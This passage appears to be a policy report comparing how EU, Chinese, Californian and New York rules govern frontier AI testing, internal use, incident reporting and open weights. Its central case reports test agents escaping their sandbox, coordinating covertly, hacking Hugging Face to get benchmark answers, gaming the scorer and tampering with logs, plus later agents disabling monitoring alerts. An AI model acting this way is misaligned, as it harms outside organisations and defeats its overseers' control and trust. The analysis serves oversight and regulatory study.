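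On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents. Regnier did not announce a case against any company.

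### Whether the AI Office can act before a launch

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The EU AI Act only partly supports this claim. It regulates models that a company places on the EU market and, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the AI Office demanded access to an unreleased model, the company could argue that the act did not yet cover the model.

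The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 52 requires companies to notify it about models they have not finished training, which would be odd if the act had no effect before launch. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its use. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the act can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

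These arguments are probably enough to justify asking a company questions before a launch, especially if it already sells other models in the EU. They are weaker support for demanding access to the unreleased model, and weaker still for stopping the launch. A company can only withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. The power to "restrict the making available on the market" might cover a first launch, but the Commission would have to defend that interpretation in court. Even if it won, it would have to act before the launch, because the company does not have to wait for the AI Office to finish its review.

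The AI Office has informal influence. It can tell a company during technical discussions that its safeguards look inadequate, and the company has reason to listen because it could be fined 3 percent of its turnover. Virkkunen has also argued publicly that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. But a company that disagrees can release the model and defend its decision afterwards.

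If it does, the AI Office has to build a case while people are using the model. It may need to request more documents and then run its own evaluation. The testing alone would take four weeks if it lasted the 20 business days that Samwald and colleagues suggest. The Commission might be able to restrict the model before this work is finished, though no restriction can recover weights that people have already downloaded. A draft of the August regulation provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, but the Future of Life Institute's summary of the final version does not mention them.

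### Thresholds set by companies and the expertise to check them

The code lets each company set the level of risk it will accept. Two developers could therefore test equally dangerous models and make opposite decisions about release, and the one with the looser limit would launch first. Competition gives both a reason to loosen their limits. Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under pressure will release products they have not tested enough.

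The best defence of this arrangement is that nobody yet knows the right limits. If the drafters had fixed a maximum failure rate in July 2025, it might have been too strict for some models and useless for others a year later. The code also leaves companies less room to be vague than SB 53 does, because the levels have to be measurable and the company has to justify them to an official who can read the whole document. The AI Office can compare several companies' frameworks and ask the company with the loosest limit to justify it.

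This defence works only if the AI Office challenges weak limits. A weak limit does not in itself break the act, so the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute argues that warnings from others may matter because the Commission has promised to trust signatories more. A majority of the scientific panel can issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Businesses that build on a model can complain, and national authorities can ask the Commission to act.

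The AI Office also needs people who can judge the quality of a company's evidence. National governments share the enforcement of the AI Act as a whole (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), but only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. If the Commission is short of experts, no national regulator can take over. Virkkunen acknowledged to TVN24 that the models had become harder to assess and that the work required great expertise and enough time. AI companies are trying to hire many of the same specialists.

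The Commission responds that it prepared the necessary structures and skills before August 2026. It also has a 60-member scientific panel and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Outside experts can help with a single difficult evaluation, but they are a poor substitute for permanent staff who read every report and follow each company over several years.

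The AI Office sent its safety questions to only about ten developers, so it needs far fewer reviewers than the CAC. But these reviewers have to understand virology, cyberattacks and the ways a model might escape control.

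## Training, testing and use inside the company

A developer can use a model inside the company for months before any outsider tries it, and may never release it. Its engineers can use the model to write software, run experiments or attack practice targets, often with fewer safeguards than a public product has. China's generative AI rules do not cover this work. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require some information about it, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, but none of the three gives officials a clear power to stop it.

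### China's exemption for work that is not public

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" (AGORA's translation) but have not offered a generative AI service to the mainland public.

The government added this exemption after consulting on an April 2023 draft, which covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the word "develops", stopped covering companies that serve the public only indirectly, and made the exemption explicit.

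The inspection and penalty rules also apply only to providers, which the measures define as those who use the technology to offer a generative AI service. Under Article 19, a provider must cooperate with inspectors, explain its training data and algorithms, and give them technical help. Under Article 21, officials can suspend a provider's service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. A laboratory that offers no generative AI service is not a provider and has no service for officials to suspend.

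The text is less clear about a company such as Alibaba, which has public AI services and may also have unreleased models. Read literally, the exemption covers only organisations that have never served the public, so Alibaba would not qualify. But the measures apply only to the use of AI to serve the public, so they probably don't cover its unreleased models. The CAC might still ask about those models when Alibaba next files a product.

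The exemption makes sense in rules about public opinion, because a model that only engineers can use cannot spread forbidden content to the public. It makes less sense for a model that can break into computer networks, which can do damage even if it has no public users. Other Chinese laws, including those against hacking, still apply to the laboratory, but the Interim Measures don't require it to tell anyone that it has the model.

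### Summaries of internal use in California and New York

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models every three months. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing, and the office does not have to agree. Companies can find the confidential channel for these summaries on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity unit.

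SB 53 requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment of internal use, but does not specify how often it must assess that use or which tests it must run. A company that assessed nothing in a given quarter therefore appears to have nothing to summarise, and it would break the law only if its own framework had promised an assessment. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that this kind of duty gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or do them less thoroughly. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessment itself.

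SB 53 also doesn't define internal use. Engineers who write software with an unreleased model are clearly using it. But a company could argue that running a model through a safety test is "development" rather than "use", since the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists the two separately. If a court agreed, the company could leave its riskiest experiments out of the summaries.

The Office of Emergency Services can do little with the summaries it receives. It must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act lets the office pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The act also does not let the office demand the full assessment behind a summary or order the company to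 add a safeguard. If a company sends no summary, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing "confusing". If a summary showed that a model had begun to deceive its developer, the federal government would be best able to respond but might never receive the information.

New York's law is a little stronger. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive similar summaries every three months and may share them with other government agencies, including the attorney general. The office could also write rules requiring details that California's law leaves to the company, but it will have no power to stop a company from using a model internally either.

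### The EU Code during development

A company that has signed the EU Code must test a model during development. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, that a signatory runs at "trigger points" set in its framework. A trigger point can depend on time, the computing power used so far, the stage of development, or who can use the model and with what tools. For example, a company might run an automated hacking test each time the computing power used for training doubles, and again before giving the model internet access.

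If the results are worrying, the company must widen the assessment. It may continue development only while it finds the risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such condition, so a company in California can go ahead whatever its own review finds, unless its framework forbids it.

The AI Office sees the framework early, but the code does not require companies to submit every test result during development. Most of the evidence arrives with the Model Report at launch. A company that never intends to launch a model may never write a Model Report on it, and the dispute over Article 52 shows that the Commission's powers over models not on the market are uncertain. The EU has the strictest rules on what a company must do during development, but its officials may learn little about a model that is never released.

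### What counts as an incident, and how soon a company must report it

Officials are more likely to hear about an unreleased model if something goes wrong. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
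- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York uses the same definition, and so does SB 315, a similar law that Illinois has passed. The EU Code and China's rules start from other kinds of harm.

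| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery of the risk | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
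| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or public safety agency |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
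| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content, or illegal activity by users | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Serious incident on critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Sector regulator and police |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Serious incident at most other network operators | 4 hours | Provincial CAC office |

The EU deadlines come from the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues and run from the time a company learns that its model was involved. The Chinese deadlines, which are set in hours, come from the CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. These measures apply whether or not a product is public, so the exemption in the Interim Measures does not excuse a laboratory from reporting a serious incident on its own network. But they deal with damage to networks and data, so a laboratory would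 not have to report under them that its model had deceived its engineers if the deception caused no such damage.

California usually gives companies more time than New York to report an incident, and the reports can be very short. The office's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

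The threshold for reporting is also high. Three of California's four categories of incident require injury or catastrophic damage, by which time the government would probably know about the incident anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model should be reportable even if it harms nobody. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

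### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult benchmark of hacking ability. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full capabilities, and confined them to isolated environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

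The agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They took over some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical or outside their task.

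| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected system and resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents are behind it |
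| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. Three outside investigators published theirs, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the same day, after a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the investigators found that the agents had worked for days on ways to make the test's scorer accept cheating and had tried to tamper with logs.

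The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but both periods exclude the warnings in May. Mission Local adds that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The dates when OpenAI noticed the problem, which matter for any legal deadline, therefore come from OpenAI.

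### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank IAPS also says the attack likely fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

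Under the text of SB 53, this is a closer question than Snow's answer suggests. The duty to report incidents covers any frontier model a company has, including an unreleased research model. Otherwise, the form's question about internal use would be pointless. OpenAI owed no transparency report on the model because it had not deployed it in the legal sense, but that does not affect the duty to report incidents. The model almost certainly passed the law's computing threshold if it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

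Nobody was injured and the known losses were far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. The attack arguably met two of that category's three requirements.

**Deception.** Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The attempts to tamper with logs, which became public in August, are much better evidence of deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the program that marked the test, and that this program is not one of the company's "controls or monitoring". The isolated environment was clearly a control, but the agents may have escaped it by exploiting software flaws without deceiving anybody.

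**The exception for evaluations.** SB 53's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking against practice targets and did not expect the agents to attack a real company, so the exception arguably does not apply, a view Arnold and Llerena share. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reports that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

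Arnold and Llerena consider a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack did little damage compared with the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the three ways a catastrophe could happen listed in SB 53. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The law doesn't specify how to measure an increase in risk or what to compare it with.

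A cautious company would have filed a report, since filing would have taken almost no effort. A company that did not file has a reasonable defence, and the agency in charge agrees with that defence. However, Snow gave his answer 16 days before the August reports, and the evidence of deception is stronger now. No court has decided the question.

If the attack was reportable, and OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, the deadline in California was 4 August. The 24-hour limit would not have applied, because the attack posed no imminent risk of death or serious injury. A court might choose an earlier discovery date if it found that OpenAI's staff had seen enough in late May. The deadline would then have passed in June, before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

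New York's act was not yet in force, but its 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July at the latest. The 72-hour period also starts when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so companies cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding.

In the EU, the attack fits best under serious cybersecurity breaches, so a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI has signed the code, but whether the code applied depends on the model. The research model was never meant for the market, so OpenAI could argue that the AI Act did not cover it. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two models was unreleased. OpenAI says agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In any case, the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

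A Chinese laboratory in OpenAI's position would not have had to report the incident under the Interim Measures. The cybersecurity rules might have required it to report within four hours, because the agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. That deadline would have applied only if the damage was serious enough under those rules, where severity depends mainly on disrupted systems, lost data and financial losses.

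OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all of these deadlines except the Chinese one. KQED reports that a spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary reports than the state would have learned from SB 53's four-item form. A legal duty matters more with a company that would prefer to say nothing. Hugging Face had already made the attack public by the time OpenAI identified itself.

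### Anthropic's disclosure and a later incident at OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar escape. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

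KQED points out that other developers' models may have escaped without the developers saying so. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so outsiders cannot check by requesting them.

A later incident may fit the definition better than the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press's account of the attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The alerts were clearly part of OpenAI's monitoring, and the exception for evaluations would not apply if the agents did this during ordinary work. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the incident demonstrated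 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Who could have stopped the tests

In July 2026 no authority could readily have used these AI laws to halt OpenAI's tests. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and forward reports. The attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, but the act does not mention an order to stop testing. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to models on the EU market and did not begin until August, so at most it could later have affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese officials could have suspended a public service, but that would not have stopped a test on an unreleased model. A Chinese company would probably obey an informal request from the CAC to stop, but the CAC would first have to know about the test.

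General law reaches further. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, he argued that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November, he filed a lawsuit asking a court to order changes at the company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states has asked OpenAI for information, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A court order could restrict future tests, but Bonta sued four months after the attack.

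State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required a way to shut models down, but OpenAI could already stop its tests and began to do so on the day of the security alert. By then, it had missed the attack for more than a week. OpenAI says its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running the system on these tests. If that estimate, made in hindsight, is roughly right, a duty to monitor models during tests would have helped more than a shutdown requirement. OpenAI has since asked California to add such a monitoring duty to SB 53.

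OpenAI itself decided to make the pauses that followed, and it chose which work to pause and what evidence would be enough to restart. The company shut away the research model's weights and delayed training runs. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. OpenAI described significant costs and delays to its research, some of which was already resuming under new controls.

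OpenAI has also tightened its own rules. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI can drop these rules without telling the state if they remain internal policy, but if it puts them in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty when the company breaks them.

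## Releasing model weights and deploying abroad

If officials find a fault in a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, they can tell the company to fix it or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can take down the download page and release a corrected version, but people who already have the old file can keep running it and sharing copies.

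Publishing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter requests and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded file, and a user with some technical skill can remove them by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

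In the earlier example of the dangerous virus, testers got around the company's safeguards in 20 of 100 attempts. If the company published the weights, that figure would matter much less, because users could remove the safeguards. Officials would need to know what the model can do without safeguards.

Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers value open weights because they can run the model on their own machines and change its settings. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson do not say whether the hackers downloaded the weights or used DeepSeek's online service.

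A more durable safeguard is to leave the dangerous ability out of the model. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was cost-effective but "not perfect".

### The Chinese filing and published weights

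China's Interim Measures do not mention model weights, and a developer that only posts a file for download does not generate content for the public. Read literally, the measures let it publish the weights without a filing. Officials could argue that a download page is also a service, but the definition of a provider fits a chatbot operator much better.

Whoever uses the weights to offer a public service in China must file. If a company in Chengdu downloads an open model and runs a public chatbot on its own servers, it must complete the full filing. A programmer who runs the same model at home does not have to file, and neither does a company in Brazil that serves only Brazilians. The CAC can therefore keep a chatbot off the Chinese market while the model behind it circulates everywhere else.

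It is harder to establish whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has published weights before completing a filing. The CAC's lists cover services, not releases of weights, and a filed service can apparently switch to a newer model without a new entry. A company's presence on the list therefore does not show that officials tested a particular model before its weights were released. Ding and Anderson report that before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it conducted security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. They mention no filing for that release or the others they describe, but they were writing about cyberattacks and may have had no reason to ask about filings.

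### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls that would apply to model weights. Their Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

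According to another law firm's guide, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited technologies include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents used in such systems. The restricted technologies include tools that find software vulnerabilities, translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages, chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

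Two entries depend on training data. A company could not export a model it offers as a service if it trained the model on China's "core data", and would need a licence if it used "important data". The cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries could cover a model even if the data never leaves China. The draft exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the model meets several other conditions.

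A separate entry covers the largest and strongest models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- the company used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times reports that the last two tests apply to models trained on important data, but both law firms list the data rule and the capability tests separately.

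"Core technology" includes weights, source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or making it run faster. A company that has published its weights but kept its training code private would therefore still need a licence to send that code abroad.

### Which models the three tests cover

The first test uses the same threshold as California and New York but does not yet seem to cover any Chinese model on the market. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Four Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

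A model can pass the parameter test while falling far short on computing power because many Chinese laboratories use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, a word or fragment of a word. The last Qwen model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token:

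6 × 95 billion × 175 trillion tokens ≈ 10^26 operations

If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A threshold based only on computing power therefore misses some very large models. ChinaTalk notes that a laboratory can avoid the parameter test by designing a model just below 2 trillion parameters. But laboratories may not want to stay that small, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

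The top-ten test is the vaguest. It refers to rankings by leading testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but does not name any. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. Rankings often differ, so a company may struggle to tell whether it needs a licence.

### Ways to take a model abroad

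Whether a covered model needs a licence also depends on how foreigners access it. On the day of the announcement, the Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the main question was whether restricted technology moved out of China. A foreign customer who uses the model through a website receives its answers but not its weights.

| How the company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
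|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| On its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| By giving a foreign customer the weights to run | Licence |
| By publishing the weights for the first time | Licence, which can be automatic |
| From weights already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

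The ministry says automatic licences will let companies export almost as soon as they report. If so, officials will have little time to test an open model before release. Akin understands these licences to cover only restricted technologies, so they would not help a company publish prohibited ones, such as the tools for writing malicious code.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on these arrangements before the final rules appear. For example, the ministry has not defined a "lightweight" version, so a company could try to use that label for a slightly smaller copy of its full model.

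### Registration and the claim about DeepSeek and MiniMax

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it also covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases.

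The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that developed AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence once the catalogue is final.

The rules do not explicitly require companies to register before publishing weights. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the model, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and it believes the government is collecting information before deciding what to license.

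DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, appear to have registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that both had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence. The post as quoted does not name the models or describe any safety tests. The Standard reported that neither company immediately replied to questions, so the claim depends on an account with an interest in showing that business could continue as usual.

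### After the comment period

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the government does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, treats the controls as a proposal. Both notes may be older than their posting dates suggest, since the second refers to the comment period as if it were still open.

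Some companies have become more cautious about releasing weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, although Qwen has been among the most downloaded families of open models. Ding and Anderson connect this and the cuts in hacking abilities to the October proposal. The draft may have contributed, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep weights private, because customers must then pay for access. Z.ai's security review took place two months before the draft. ChinaTalk had pointed out an incentive to publish instead, since a company can avoid the licence by publishing a large model before the rules are final, because the controls will not cover technology already in the public domain.

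### Safety check or control of a strategic asset

The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its first reason. It says terrorists or other hostile groups could attack critical infrastructure with AI that writes malicious code, and that the controls will help keep AI under human control. It describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also say that the catalogue should prevent the "outflow of core technologies". ChinaTalk argues that China's leaders see this as part of national security, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property helps to prevent major risks. It classifies the entries on large models, chips and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property, and those on cyberattacks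 and training data as mainly about state security.

Other analysts put more weight on power and trade. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance" because it covered industries in which China has a growing advantage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) links the month's other controls, on products such as tunnel boring machines and drones, to China's search for new leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths.

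The safety explanation is convincing for the ban on malicious code but much weaker for the large-model entry. The entry's criteria do not include whether a model can help with an attack or a biological weapon. A company could even need a licence because its model ranked among the ten safest in the world, which makes sense only if the government wants to keep good technology in the country.

Excluding websites and APIs from the controls fits either purpose, since the company keeps its technology and can block customers who misuse it. Automatically licensing open releases serves neither well, because rivals can copy the model and criminals can run it. It makes more sense as a way to support Chinese companies, which have won users around the world by publishing their weights. For now, the controls mainly give the ministry advance notice of these releases and a licensing system it could tighten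 later.

### Open weights in California and New York

Publishing weights counts as deployment in both states, so a large frontier developer must have its framework and transparency report online by the time it uploads the weights.

Neither law requires additional tests when a company releases model weights, even though the release can't be reversed. The company may limit its published results to the version that still refuses harmful requests, unless its own framework promises to test what happens when users retrain the model. It must not mislead readers about the risk.

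The duty to report incidents also works less well after an open release, because a company can see suspicious activity on its own service but not on computers where other people run the model. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident, and the company may never discover one that happens on someone else's computer.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K3's developer used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it. If that is right, these rules would not apply to the model. An American company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model of similar ability would have to publish a report before releasing it.

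### The limit on the EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its duties. If a developer publishes the weights, architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence, it need not prepare technical documentation for officials or separate information for businesses that build on the model. A non-EU developer also does not need a representative in the EU. Copyright and training-data duties still apply.

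The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Openness can replace some paperwork, because anyone can examine the model, but it does not reduce the danger of what the model can do. Recital 112 of the act notes that developers may find it harder to take the necessary measures after an open-source release, which is one reason the act requires them to notify the Commission early.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is low enough to cover the largest Chinese models, and a free download can count as placing a model on the EU market. The act's systemic-risk duties apply if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot publishes a model above that threshold in the EU, even though none of them has signed the Code of Practice.

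The code is stricter for companies that have signed it. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they release the model, including against attacks such as fine-tuning. In the virus example, the company could not rely on filters that users would not download with the model. It would have to remove the dangerous ability before release or explain why giving everyone the model's full abilities was acceptable.

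The table compares the duties for two imaginary models. It assumes that a Chinese company with annual revenue above $500 million wants to publish each model's weights worldwide in January 2027, that China's draft has not changed, and that the American laws apply to the company.

| Rules | 2.4 trillion parameters, 2 × 10^25 operations | 1 trillion parameters, 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI filing | Nothing for the weights alone | Nothing for the weights alone |
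| China, Announcement 48 | Registration, or an automatic licence once the catalogue is final | Registration, or an automatic licence once the catalogue is final |
| California and New York | Nothing | Framework and transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Notification, risk assessment and safeguards | Notification, risk assessment and safeguards |

The EU has the strongest requirements for both models, but the Commission may not see the full test results until after release. Once it had read them, it could still limit the damage from a hosted model by restricting access, but if the weights had been published, it could only have the official download page removed.

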